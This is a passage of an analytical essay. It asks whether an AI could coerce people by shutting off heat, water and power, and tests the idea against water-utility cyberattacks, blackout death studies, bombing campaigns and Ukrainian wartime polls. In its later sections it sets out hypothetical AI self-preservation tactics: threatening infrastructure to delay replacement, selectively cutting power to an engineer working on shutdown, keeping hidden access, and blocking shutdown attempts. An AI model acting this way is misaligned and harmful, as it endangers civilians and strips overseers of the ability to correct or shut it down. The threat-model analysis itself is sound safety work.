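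CBS News reports that workers made the repair by isolating the affected system and restoring a backup, while OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) attributes it to manual control of the pump. The workers may have done both. Staff had noticed the fault before any automatic alarm reached them, and learned only later that other towns had the same problem.

The attacks affected more than 30 Minnesota water systems. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that attackers reached controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations in Plymouth, and that staff disconnected the controllers and ran the sites by hand. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that nine systems in Michigan were also affected and that most of the utilities kept running under manual control.

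Some places fared worse than Braham. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). In August, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* raised the count to at least 12. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* also mentions orders to boil water.

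The totals still overstate the harm. Minnesota officials called a system "impacted" if investigators found malicious activity in it, whether or not anyone lost water, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. It seems that a few towns had trouble and that staff in many others had to turn pumps on and off themselves.

As in Poland, the attackers changed passwords and network addresses so that operators could no longer see or control their equipment. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims. An attacker who learns how to enter one such network may be able to enter others that the same contractor set up. At least one utility found that someone had altered the control programs at several of its sites. Such tampering could do more harm than a lockout, because staff may not notice it and may even restore the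 altered programs from a contaminated backup.

US officials suspected Iran, then at war with the United States, but told CBS News that someone else might have imitated Iranian hackers to inflame the conflict. The American agencies had already warned in April of attacks on water systems by groups affiliated with Iran (EPA, 2026). Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, treats the July attacks as Iranian. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* says only that Iran is suspected.

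NDTV also reports that hackers raised the temperature of hundreds of supermarket refrigerators in Europe to as much as 49°C, spoiling food. This is a closer parallel to the household devices in the leverage argument.

Ransomware, an ordinary crime in which attackers lock computers until the victim pays, caused one of the longest known periods of manual operation at an American waterworks. It hit the control system of a treatment plant in North Dakota in early 2026. Staff ran the plant by hand for about 16 hours during the recovery, according to WaterISAC (2026), the water industry's centre for sharing threat information.

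### Why most of the outages were short

In most of these cases the attackers interfered with the controls but left the pumps, breakers and turbines working, and someone who knew the equipment could reach it within hours. The FBI and EPA list the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly each water utility was affected. Storage also helped. A full water tower gave staff two days to make a repair that took 90 minutes.

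The attack on American water systems was also less concentrated than you might guess from the number of victims. Each town had its own workers, so 30 towns could make 30 repairs at the same time. Wind farm substations, by contrast, usually have no staff, and many may depend on the same few contractors. As a hypothetical example, if 20 crews each needed two days per damaged site, they could repair 30 sites in four days, but 300 sites would take them a month.

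That calculation assumes the crews have spare parts and clean copies of the control programs. The smaller Polish plant recovered quickly because it had usable backups. At the larger plant, the attackers tried to destroy the data on the computers and servers. If they had stopped the controllers at one plant and also wiped every copy of the control programs they could reach, staff without an offline copy might have needed days or weeks to rebuild the programs. No known attack on a civilian utility has succeeded in doing both.

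None of these attacks has wrecked large machines at many sites, although the Aurora test showed that commands alone can destroy one generator. There is therefore good evidence that people can restore service quickly by hand after attacks that lock them out of working equipment. There is almost no experience of attacks that ruin equipment in many places. The shortage of crews and parts suggests that recovery from such an attack would be far slower, which would matter a great deal to people without heat in a Polish January.

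The Ukrainian companies showed in 2016 that manual operation can last a long time where people are used to it. They had old equipment with working hand controls and staff who remembered how to use them. The sixteen hours of manual operation in North Dakota are much weaker evidence about whether a small crew could keep a modern plant going for a month.

The attackers' aims also limit the comparison with an AI seeking obedience. In Poland they demanded nothing, hid their identity and then destroyed the device through which they had entered the smaller plant. Destroying it made them harder to trace, but also meant they could not easily have repeated the shutdown or reversed it in exchange for a concession. An AI trying to coerce people would have to keep its access while hundreds of engineers searched for it.

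### Attacks nobody knows about

CERT Polska might have attributed the attack on the smaller Polish plant to a contractor's mistake if the other attacks had not happened on the same day. It recommends that companies also report failures they cannot explain, which The Record notes is more than the EU's NIS2 rules require. Attackers have probably caused other short outages, in Poland and elsewhere, that operators fixed without suspecting an attack.

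Adding those cases would strengthen the pattern of quick recovery, because a long or widespread outage is much harder to mistake for routine trouble. Access that intruders have gained but not yet used weakens the pattern. Poland's domestic intelligence agency reported, without naming a culprit, that intruders had reached the control systems of several water plants and could have changed how important equipment ran, creating a "direct risk" to supply, according to United24 Media. United24 Media also reported that in August 2025 the authorities stopped an intrusion into the water system of a large Polish city, which Gawkowski said happened "at the last minute".

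A government with that kind of access has a reason to save it for a war, because an attack would reveal the access and prompt the victim to fix the weakness. An AI planning to coerce people would have the same reason to wait. The attacks on record may therefore come disproportionately from intruders who were willing to give up their access for a small effect, and the most damaging attacks may not have been tried yet.

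## What happens to people when power, heat and water stop

The known attacks on heat, water and power mostly ended too soon to show what a long shutdown does to people. Lviv's worst-hit buildings were without heating for nearly two days, and the Polish utilities' customers did not lose service. The best evidence therefore comes from outages of all kinds, including those caused by storms, equipment failures and arson. At first the cause makes little difference to someone at home, because a flat cools at the same rate whether a storm or a hostile command stopped the boiler. The cause matters later, when it affects how long repairs take and whether anyone nearby can help.

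### The first day of a winter blackout

*What happens during a blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011), a report by the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment, describes what would happen if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. The scenario is based on interviews, company surveys and shorter outages, so its timings are estimates. Many of them depend on how long batteries and fuel tanks are expected to last.

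Lights go out, and lifts, trams and electric trains stop at once. Traffic lights also fail, and the resulting accidents and jams slow ambulances for the first few hours. Rescuers have to free people from lifts and stranded trains. During the August 2003 blackout in the northern United States, they carried out 800 lift rescues, according to *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*. In New York, people in buildings of more than six floors could also lose their water, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*.

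Most modern landline phones stop immediately because they need mains power. Mobile phones have batteries, but so many people call at once that the network overloads within minutes, and then the masts lose power too. After a snowstorm cut power to the Münsterland region in 2005, researchers questioned 592 residents and found that 88 per cent had been unable to use their landline and 73 per cent their mobile phone. Battery and car radios keep working and become many people's main source of news.

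The Berlin outage of January 2026 showed that this weakness remains. According to the city's government, the Senat von Berlin, the fire service's control room could take emergency calls throughout, but mobile masts in the affected area had failed, so some callers may have had no signal. The fire service knew of no serious medical incident that resulted, though it might never hear about someone who could not call.

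Cash machines and most card readers also stop immediately. Small banks close their counters within a day, while large ones can serve customers for several days. Petermann and colleagues noted that Germans made 65 per cent of their retail payments in cash and carried an average of 118 euros. People now pay by card more often, so many would probably run out of cash sooner.

Water pressure drops four to eight hours after the power fails, and outlying areas lose their supply first. Later on the first day, doctors' surgeries close because they are too cold to use. Most people still expect the power to return soon, so they put off shopping.

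How quickly things get worse depends largely on backup power. The study gives these estimates:

| Service | How long backup power lasts |
|---|---|
| Mobile phone masts | 15 minutes to 8 hours |
| Digital radio for police, fire and ambulance crews | 2 hours |
| Local telephone exchanges | 2 hours in the countryside, up to 6 in small towns and up to 48 in large cities |
| Livestock farms | About 24 hours |
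| Hospitals | 1 to 2 days |
| Food warehouses | About 34 hours on average, among those surveyed |
| Waterworks with generators | About 5 days |
| Large banks | About a week |

The emergency services' radio had become more fragile. The analogue system, which a digital one was replacing, could run for four to eight hours without mains power.

### From the second day to the second week

After the first day, fuel becomes the main problem. Germany keeps large reserves, mostly in tanks above ground, so tankers can fill up by gravity. But officials have to decide which hospital or waterworks gets the next delivery, and with the phones down, they have no clear picture of which ones are running out. Hardly any petrol stations have generators, so many ambulances and delivery lorries cannot refuel.

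Food warehouses in the affected area close within two days, and shop shelves empty within two to five days. Petermann and colleagues expect the stocks in shops and homes to be largely gone by the end of the first week if no deliveries arrive. On large farms, many pigs and chickens die once the ventilation, heating and water stop.

Waterworks with generators can save fuel by running at 30 to 60 per cent of their normal output, but this may lower the pressure or mean that people have to boil their water. Germany also has about 5,200 emergency wells. A typical well is designed to pump 6 cubic metres an hour for 15 hours a day, which is enough for 6,000 people at 15 litres each a day. Together the wells could supply about 31 million people, more than a third of the population. People would have to carry the water home, which is hard for anyone who is frail or lives on a high floor.

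Sewage can become a problem even where some water is still running. Many of the pumps that lift it through the pipes have no backup power, so it can overflow. People can flush a toilet with a bucket, but too little water then flows through the sewers to carry the waste away, so the pipes block and the risk of disease grows. In the Münsterland, workers emptied the pumping stations with mobile pumps and took the sewage away in farm slurry tankers, but this would hardly be possible in a large city.

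Hospitals keep working longer than most other medical services, so they receive more patients than they can treat. Care homes and dialysis centres send them patients, and relatives bring in people whose home medical equipment has stopped. Hospital generators typically supply 5 to 10 per cent of normal power, enough for emergency operations and ventilators but not for large scanners or the canteen. Insulin and blood products run short within days.

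Dialysis patients have the least time in a power outage, because a person whose kidneys have failed completely can survive only days or weeks without treatment. When the study appeared, 60,000 to 80,000 people in Germany depended on dialysis, and most dialysis centres probably had no emergency power. The study cites an estimate that more than 10,000 people would die if the outage lasted several weeks.

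Petermann and colleagues conclude that preventing "a collapse of society as a whole" would be almost impossible. They have better evidence for the failure of pumps and generators than for this conclusion, which also depends on how people behave. They call many common assumptions about panic and antisocial behaviour dubious.

### Counting the dead in Texas

In February 2021 a severe freeze disabled power stations and gas supplies in Texas while demand for heating soared. The grid operator cut off millions of homes to prevent a complete collapse. The state health department eventually counted 246 deaths from the storm, as Insurance Journal (2022) reports:

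| Cause | Deaths | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 161 | 65% |
| Existing illness made worse, for example by interrupted dialysis or oxygen | 25 | 10% |
| Road accidents | 22 | 9% |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 19 | 8% |
| Fires | 10 | 4% |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 | 4% |

Of the people who died of cold, 125 were 60 or older. Dangerous driving conditions caused the road deaths, so many might have happened even if the power had stayed on. Most of the carbon monoxide and fire deaths were probably connected to the outage, because people without power burn fuel indoors or run generators too close to their homes.

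An official count of this kind depends on someone linking each death to the storm. If a woman with heart disease dies in an unheated house, her death certificate may mention only her heart. Researchers therefore also estimate excess deaths:

excess deaths = deaths that occurred − deaths expected without the event

Excess-death estimates use earlier years to calculate the expected number of deaths. Peter Aldhous of BuzzFeed News, who used this method for Texas, told Texas Standard that deaths showed "a very clear spike" during the outages. His team's best estimate was 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978, according to KUT (2021), an Austin radio station. The low end of that range is 180 more than the final official count.

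The two totals measure different things. Excess deaths include everyone who died because of the storm, even if they never lost power. However, BuzzFeed News found no similar spike in neighbouring states where the storm hit hard but outages were smaller, which suggests that the outage caused much of the increase.

Covid-19 makes the estimate less certain because it killed many people that winter, and the number changed from week to week. The statistician Ariel Karlinsky, who had advised BuzzFeed News, later separated out the Covid deaths and arrived at 814, which he called "very, very preliminary" (KUT, 2022). The true number may never be known, experts told The Texas Tribune (2022), but it was probably several hundred higher than the official 246.

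### A small rise in Spain

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was shorter than the one in Texas, and the weather was mild. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a 49-member expert panel found that the causes included excessive voltage, oscillations (repeated swings in the flow of power) and generators that cut their output too quickly. The panel did not list a cyberattack among the causes. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, adds that too much renewable energy did not cause the collapse.

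Officials confirmed eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four resulted from fires or fumes after people used other sources of light, heat or power. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) looked for deaths that officials had missed. It compared three statistical models of daily deaths in 22 regions between 2010 and 2024, all of which allowed for temperature, season, public holidays and Covid-19. It then used the most accurate model to predict how many people would have died that week without a blackout.

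Spain had 167 more deaths than expected over three days (range 28 to 300), almost all of them on the two days after the blackout. Women aged 85 or older accounted for 98 of the extra deaths. Portugal had no clear increase. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that Portugal may have had better backup power or better-organised care for the elderly, but they had no data on causes of death to test this.

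An earlier analysis found an increase of about the same size but differed on who died. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's routine monitoring system and found 147 excess deaths over the same three days, 94 of them among people aged 65 to 84. The range for the total was from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so their data alone could not rule out chance.

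The Spanish figures show that small effects are hard to detect with this method. Based on the monitoring system's data, about 3,500 people would have died in those three days anyway, and that number varies for many reasons. An increase of 167 is just large enough to detect. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate falls to 72 extra deaths, with a range from 202 fewer than expected to 319 more. The longer period includes more days with power, which makes a brief effect harder to see.

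Some of the people who died may have been so ill that they would have died within days anyway. In that case, deaths would rise and soon afterwards fall below normal, as they seem to have done in Spain. Researchers call this mortality displacement. An excess of 167 deaths therefore does not measure how much life people lost.

### Lasting effects in New York and Florida

New York's blackout of August 2003 seems to have had a more lasting effect. It began when power lines in Ohio touched trees, while a failed alarm system left operators unaware of the danger. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites a study that found about 90 excess deaths in the city, an increase of 28 per cent, with people aged 65 to 74 at greatest risk. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* reports that the risk of death stayed above normal for the rest of the month.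 If the blackout had killed only people who were already close to death, the risk should have fallen below normal afterwards.

Accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent and other deaths by 25 per cent. But accidents normally cause only a small share of deaths, so most of the extra deaths must have been from illness. The researchers thought that heat, air pollution, climbing stairs, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies might all have contributed, but they could not tell how much each had mattered.

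The Florida study, *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, separates the effect of losing power from that of bad weather more convincingly. It compared nursing-home residents whose homes lost power after Hurricane Irma in 2017 with residents whose homes did not. Deaths were about 25 per cent higher after seven days in the homes that lost power, and about 10 per cent higher after 30 days. Both groups had been through the same hurricane, though the storm may have been worse where the power failed. The residents also had staff to look after them, which many frail people living alone do not.

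Other studies have found smaller effects or none. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite increases of 2 to 6 per cent after lesser outages in New York, and of 11 per cent after a typhoon blackout around Tokyo in 2019. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, which also covered the Tokyo area, found little effect on deaths. An outage that may do little harm on a mild evening could kill many people in a heatwave or hard frost.

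### Berlin without power for four days

The Berlin outage is the closest recent example of a long winter shutdown in a modern European city. On Saturday 3 January 2026, arsonists set fire to a bridge carrying power cables. According to the Senat von Berlin (2026), the fire was noticed at 6:12 a.m. and the power failed 14 minutes later. About 45,000 households, or 100,000 people, lost power, as did 74 care homes. OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026) calls it the city's longest outage since 1945.

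Most of the Lichterfelde district had power again from Sunday afternoon. Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026) reported that about 24,700 households still had no power on Tuesday, but all the care homes were back on the grid. The grid company reconnected everyone by Wednesday, within 100 hours of the attack, but expects the permanent repairs to take most of the year (Stromnetz Berlin, 2026).

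It is hard to say whether anyone died as a result. The Senat von Berlin (2026) reported that a police database listed eight deaths for 3 to 7 January 2026, compared with six for the same dates in 2025 and two to four in each of the four years before that. Some of these deaths may have been caused by events outside the affected area.

These figures cannot show whether deaths rose, so the low numbers are not evidence that four days without power in winter are safe. At Germany's usual death rate, about 16 people in a population of 100,000 would die in five days, so the database evidently covers only some deaths. Even with a complete record, an increase as large as New York's would mean only four or five more deaths, which could easily be chance.

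### Who is most at risk, and for how long

People who depend on electrical medical equipment are at risk within hours. After Hurricane Sandy cut power to more than two million New Yorkers in 2012, dialysis treatments were disrupted and more people went to emergency departments with kidney and breathing problems. Older people are more vulnerable to cold, and people with limited mobility may be unable to leave an upper floor when the lifts stop. A young adult with a car and friends elsewhere can go and stay with them. The average risk across a city is therefore a poor measure of the danger to someone who uses an oxygen machine.

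Longer outages also seem to do more harm, as a rough comparison of deaths per million residents suggests:

| Outage | Length and weather | Excess deaths | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours, mild | 167 in three days | About 4 |
| New York City, 2003 | Up to two days, summer | About 90 | About 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Several days for many homes, severe cold | 702 in a week | About 24 |

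The table cannot show how much of the difference is due to the length of the outage, because Texas was also much colder. Its death rates are for all residents, including the many Texans who kept their power, so the risk to those who lost it was probably higher than 24 in a million.

Multiplying these figures would also be an unsafe way to estimate the effects of a month-long outage, because harm is likely to grow in jumps as each reserve runs out. A hospital with two days of fuel can protect its patients for two days, but on the third it may have to move all of them at once. None of the outages in the table lasted long enough to show what happens when most hospitals and waterworks in a region run out of reserves at the same time.

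### When help cannot come from next door

In all these cases, people outside the affected area could help. In Berlin, a federal relief agency brought generators, soldiers refuelled them, and the Red Cross set up heated shelters with beds, according to RTÉ (2026). The city offered to pay for hotel rooms. A doctor on the fire service's crisis staff gathered information about residents who might need help, according to the Senat von Berlin's *Lehren aus dem Blackout in Berlin (4)* (2026). This was possible because most of Berlin still had power. In a nationwide outage, the hotels would have been cold too, and thousands of other districts would have needed the same generators.

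Recovery times from these outages are a poor guide to how long a deliberate shutdown would last, because nobody was trying to prevent the repairs. The Berlin arsonists did not come back to burn the new cables, and the outages caused by frost had no attacker. An opponent that still controlled the equipment could switch services off again as soon as staff restored them, or use false readings to send crews to the wrong places.

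In another respect, these cases may overstate the danger. A blackout stops almost everything at once. But an AI that switched off only the heating would leave people with lights, phones, working hospitals and perhaps an electric heater. The cold could still kill, as it did in Texas, but people could call an ambulance or find out which nearby buildings were warm. If the AI made its threat in advance, they would also have time to move the most vulnerable people.

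## Whether cutting off services makes people give in

The fourth premise of the leverage argument is that hardship would end people's resistance. Wars are a better test of this than the outages in Texas, Spain and Berlin, which cannot test it because nobody offered to restore the power in return for a concession. For about a century, governments have bombed cities or cut off their electricity in the hope that the inhabitants or their leaders would give in, and researchers have compared the results.

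### Bombing and surrender

The political scientist Robert Pape analysed more than thirty air campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians until they or their leaders can't bear any more, from denial, which convinces an opponent that its military plan will fail. Switching off a city's heating to make it surrender is punishment. Pape studied Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq in detail to see whether and why each government accepted the attacker's demands, and concluded that denial can work but punishment does not.

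Pape argued that Japan surrendered in 1945 because the naval blockade and the Soviet attack had ruined its leaders' plan to defeat an invasion, rather than because American bombers had burned dozens of its cities. He argued similarly that American bombing in Vietnam failed in the 1960s, when the communist forces needed few supplies, but helped bring about a settlement in 1972, when North Vietnam was fighting with tanks and large units that needed fuel.

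The defence analyst Barry Watts objected in 1997 that wars are too complicated for a few coded variables to explain. But Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter reached a similar result in a 2001 statistical study of air campaigns from 1917 to 1999. Coercion was more likely to succeed when the target's armed forces were vulnerable, while civilian vulnerability made no difference. Studies of bombing campaigns can easily miss governments that gave in to a threat before any bombs fell. If many governments did this, punishment works better than the record suggests.

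### Attacks on power grids

Thomas Griffith, a US Air Force officer, studied only electricity in *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994). The idea of bombing power stations to break an enemy's will dates from the 1930s, when instructors at an American air force school believed that Germany had lost the First World War because its people lost the will to fight. They thought bombing a few vital points in an economy could cause the same collapse.

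Griffith reviewed American attacks on the power grids of Germany, Japan, North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq. Planners hoped to lower civilian morale, pressure leaders, hamper armies or slow weapons production. He found that only slowing weapons production made sense as an aim, and only in a long war against a country that supplied itself and had no outside help.

His explanation is that a blackout mostly hurts people who cannot end the war. Leaders usually enter a conflict with strong resolve, and they prepare for power cuts. Armies need little from the public grid. The US Department of Defense used only about 1 per cent of the country's electricity, and most ground units carried their own generators. But civilians lost their water, transport and work.

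Griffith had little evidence on Iraq because most information about the 1991 war was still classified. In *Decisive Force*, the air force historian Richard Davis took a more favourable view of the attacks that blacked out every major Iraqi city and hampered the government's daily work. Even so, Iraq pulled its army out of Kuwait only after the ground attack began. In *Attacking Electrical Power*, a shorter version of his study, Griffith thanked Pape for his help, so their agreement is not fully independent.

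Serbia is harder to reconcile with their conclusions. In May 1999 NATO bombing blacked out much of the country, and in June President Slobodan Milošević agreed to withdraw his forces from Kosovo. Stephen Hosmer of RAND concluded in 2001 that Milošević had expected even heavier bombing of Serbia's infrastructure if he refused, and that the public's weariness made it easier for him to settle. Others give more weight to the loss of Russian support and the prospect of a ground invasion. Deprivation may therefore have helped in Serbia, though NATO was demanding withdrawal from one province, not the surrender of the whole country.

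### Ukraine's winters

The longest recent test is Ukraine, whose power system Russia has attacked on a large scale since October 2022. In October 2026 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russia was committing crimes against humanity by deliberately attacking the system to deprive people of energy, according to UA.News' *Rosyjskie regiony przygotowują się do ataków na obiekty energetyczne na Ukrainie*. In a poll that month, 92 per cent of Ukrainians said Russia was using the attacks to try to make life unbearable and force Ukraine to capitulate, as *56% of Ukrainians do not expect war to end before second half* (2026) reports.

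In the winter of 2025–26, some Ukrainian homes went weeks without heat and electricity in temperatures as low as −25°C, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainians know another hard winter is coming* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said one morning that about 4,000 buildings in Kyiv had no heat and nearly 60 per cent of the city had no power, the Odessa Journal reported. That was more than six times as many buildings as hackers had left without heat in Lviv.

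The attacks have since grown. *Kyiv is not ready for this* (Doluda, 2026) describes the attack of 3 November 2026 as the largest yet on Kyiv's energy system. In mid-November, almost 700,000 families across the country had no power and repairs around Kyiv were taking four days, according to *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026). The energy company DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households in Kyiv and four regions during November, according to *DTEK Explains the Increase in Power Outages in Kyiv* (UA.News, 2026), though that total probably counts many homes several times.

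### What Ukrainians have told pollsters

In August and September 2026, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) asked what Ukraine should do if Russia tried to leave people without electricity, heat and sewage that winter. Of the respondents, 77 per cent wanted to continue armed resistance, and 12 per cent would have accepted any Russian demand, even one that amounted to defeat (Grushetskyi, *Ukraine's actions in the event of Russian attempts*, 2026). When KIIS repeated the question in October, the figures were 76 and 15 per cent (LB.ua, *Опитування*, 2026), small differences that could be due to chance.

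Support for resistance was higher in October 2022, when 86 per cent wanted to fight on despite the shelling and 10 per cent wanted negotiations even at the price of concessions. The alternative to resistance in the newer question is much harsher, which should put more people off choosing it, so willingness to give in has probably grown more than the rise from 10 to 15 per cent suggests.

KIIS also regularly asks people how long they are prepared to endure the war and whether Ukraine should give up the part of Donbas it still holds in exchange for security guarantees.

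| KIIS poll in 2026 | Would endure the war as long as necessary | Reject giving up Donbas | Accept giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | 65% | 52% | 40% |
| Early March | 54% | 62% | 33% |
| Later in spring | 48% | 57% | 36% |
| July–August | 61% | 60% | 32% |
| September | 62% | | |
| October (two polls) | 62% and 63% | | |

The January figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainians grow skeptical about swift end to war, determined to fight on* (2026) come from the middle of the freezing blackouts. Willingness to endure then fell 17 points in about three months, far more than chance would explain. According to KIIS, cited in UNN's *Every second Ukrainian is ready to endure the war* (2026), the first part of the fall was mainly among people open to exchanging territory for guarantees, who may have lost heart when peace talks stalled in February.

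The cold may also have worn people down after a delay. KIIS's director noted a similar dip in the first half of 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Fewer Ukrainians now willing to endure war* (2026). Both dips came during or just after winter and later reversed, but diplomacy was also under way both times, so the polls cannot separate the two causes. The recovery has lasted into the autumn despite the renewed attacks. Aris (2026), in *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds*, and UNIAN's *Большинство украинцев готовы терпеть войну до победы над Россией* (2026) give the summer and September figures, and *63 per cent of Ukrainians are prepared to resist and endure war* gives the October figure.

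Between January and March, people became less willing to endure the war but also less willing to give up Donbas, so exhaustion with a war doesn't necessarily make people accept the enemy's terms.

### How much depends on the demand

Other polls seem to contradict KIIS. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Ukrainians who wanted to fight until victory fell from 73 per cent in 2022 to 24 per cent in April 2026, while 66 per cent wanted a negotiated end as soon as possible, according to Андрійко (2026), in *Настрої українців щодо завершення війни кардинально змінились*. But Gallup's question does not say what Ukraine would have to concede. Support varies widely with the terms:

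| What people would accept or prefer | Share | Poll in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any Russian demand, to keep power, heat and sewage | 15% | KIIS, October |
| Giving up Donbas for security guarantees | 32% | KIIS, July–August |
| Losing territory Ukraine holds for a ceasefire, on at least some terms | 45% | Online panel, October–November |
| Peace over any victory | 50% | Rating Group, November |
| A negotiated end as soon as possible | 66% | Gallup, April |
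| Freezing the front line without recognising Russia's claims, while moving towards the EU and NATO | 69% | KIIS, September |

The last figure comes from Dovhaniuk (2026), in *Poll*. KIIS's director told the German broadcaster DW that most Ukrainians would make difficult compromises but rejected plans they saw as surrender. The monthly changes in opinion under bombardment are fairly small compared with these differences.

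Rating Group conducted the most recent of these polls on 25–26 November, after the largest attack on Kyiv. Half of respondents put peace above any victory and 40 per cent put victory first, unchanged since October, according to OBOZ.UA's *Мир чи перемога* (2026). In the online panel, however, opponents of losing territory fell from 49.5 to 45 per cent between September and October, and supporters rose from 43.5 to 45, according to Slovo i Dilo's *Каждый пятый респондент теперь считает выход с территорий приемлемой ценой немедленного мира* (2026). The pollsters described the individual changes as at the edge of the margin of error.

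### What wartime polls can miss

KIIS interviews people by telephone and leaves out occupied areas and anyone who has moved abroad since the invasion. Its results therefore miss people who found the winters unbearable and could afford to leave the country, and may also miss people whose phones are dead. Some respondents may hesitate to tell a stranger that their country should surrender. The online panel, where people fill in the form alone, found more support for concessions, though it asked a different question. KIIS warns that the war adds a systematic error to the usual margin of about four points but still considers its results highly representative.

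Comparing regions gives a rough check on whether blackouts weaken resolve. Kyiv has suffered some of the worst attacks, yet 83 per cent of its residents wanted to keep resisting even without power and heat, compared with 68 per cent in the east. If blackouts were the main influence on opinion, Kyiv should be less resolute than the country as a whole. But a national sample of 1,000 probably includes only about 100 people from Kyiv, so the city's figure could be off by about eight points. Kyiv also differs from the east in its politics and distance from the front.

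### When governments cut off communications

Governments that shut down the internet during protests usually want to stop people organising, so these cases show more about whether people can still resist than about whether they become less willing to. Egypt cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, as crowds gathered in Cairo. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) that this made the unrest worse. In his account, the shutdown affected people who had taken no interest in politics, sent others into the streets to find out what was happening, and spread the protests across the city, where the police found them harder to control than one large crowd. President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later, though for many other reasons too.

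Jan Rydzak, Moses Karanja and Nicholas Opiyo found that network shutdowns in African countries did not reliably quiet protests (*Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, 2020). In an earlier study of India, Rydzak found that violent protest increased during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. He suggested that a riot needs less coordination than a peaceful march.

Shutdowns can also help the side that imposes them. Anita Gohdes found in *Pulling the Plug* (2015) that Syrian government forces killed more people during network blackouts. Protesters in Cairo could still meet in a square they all knew, but coordinating without a network was harder for scattered groups facing an organised army. An AI that cut off everyone else's communications while keeping its own would have the same advantage as the Syrian government.

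### What an AI could do that bombers could not

Past attackers could rarely cut off one household and spare the next. A family in Kyiv loses its heating whatever it thinks about Donbas, so changing its mind gains it nothing. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Stathis Kalyvas argued that indiscriminate violence often backfires for this reason, while selective violence gives people a reason to obey. An AI with access to the switches in electricity meters could punish selectively, for example by cutting off an engineer's home while she worked on shutting the AI down and restoring the supply when she stopped. This would also avoid the problem Griffith identified, because the people who suffered would be the ones making the decisions.

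To cut off only the people who were resisting, the AI would have to know who they were. If it often guessed wrong, obeying would not protect people, and the punishment would become as indiscriminate as bombing. As in any narrow outage, those cut off could also get help from people nearby who still had service.

An AI could also reward people faster for giving in. If Ukraine gave in tomorrow, its crews would still have to replace the ruined transformers, whereas an AI that had switched off the heating with a reversible command could restore it within minutes. This would persuade people only if they believed the AI would not repeat the threat. In the online panel, 29 per cent said losing territory was unacceptable because it would encourage Russia to attack again, which was the most common view. People might likewise fear that giving in to an AI would encourage it to make more threats, especially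 if it kept control of the switches.

The size of the demand could matter more than either advantage. According to Re: Russia's *Between The Inevitable and The Unreliable* (2026), many Ukrainians see the war as a fight for their nation's survival, which helps explain why so few would accept any demand. People would probably be just as stubborn if they thought an AI meant to kill or permanently rule them. But an AI could ask for something small, such as a month's delay before it is replaced, and then ask again. Many people might reasonably prefer that to a week without heat in January, though enough of these concessions could amount to surrender.

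It is also uncertain how people would react to a longer or more complete outage. Many places in Ukraine have lost power for hours, days or weeks, but no attacker has kept the whole country dark for months. Kyiv has set up heated shelters and pump rooms with their own generators (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Braced for the cold*, 2025), and crews have kept reconnecting homes. An AI that prevented all of this would create conditions that no opinion poll has covered, but it would have to stop the repairs, which Russia has not managed to do with missiles.

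### Refusing to yield but unable to resist

People who lose services can still want to resist but no longer be able to. In *A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor*, Harasym (2026) analysed answers from 170 Kyiv residents who chose to take part in a readers' survey. Their flats might have electricity but no water or working lift. The power might return briefly before going off again for 12 hours or more, which made even cooking dinner hard to plan. Someone living like this may tell a pollster that the country must fight on, but have little time or strength to help.

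If deprivation lasts long enough, people become unable to resist even if they still want to. Paris surrendered in January 1871, after a siege of more than four months had nearly exhausted its food and left its defenders with no way to continue. Sieges are therefore a better precedent than bombing for an AI that could stop every service and prevent repairs.

Griffith's one exception, slowing production in a long war against a country without outside help, would also matter more if an AI cut off power worldwide. Ukraine receives equipment and money from abroad, but in a worldwide blackout there would be no unaffected country to send transformers. Factories making spare parts would stop too, so people could lose the means to resist even if the blackout didn't affect their morale.

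Pape's distinction between punishment and denial leads to a similar worry. In the summer of 2026, 77 per cent of Ukrainians told KIIS that their country could still resist effectively, and only 12 per cent thought further resistance was futile. Their belief that they can hold out may be one reason they endure the cold. An AI that repeatedly blocked attempts to shut it down could make people lose that belief, and they might then give in even if their hardship got no worse.

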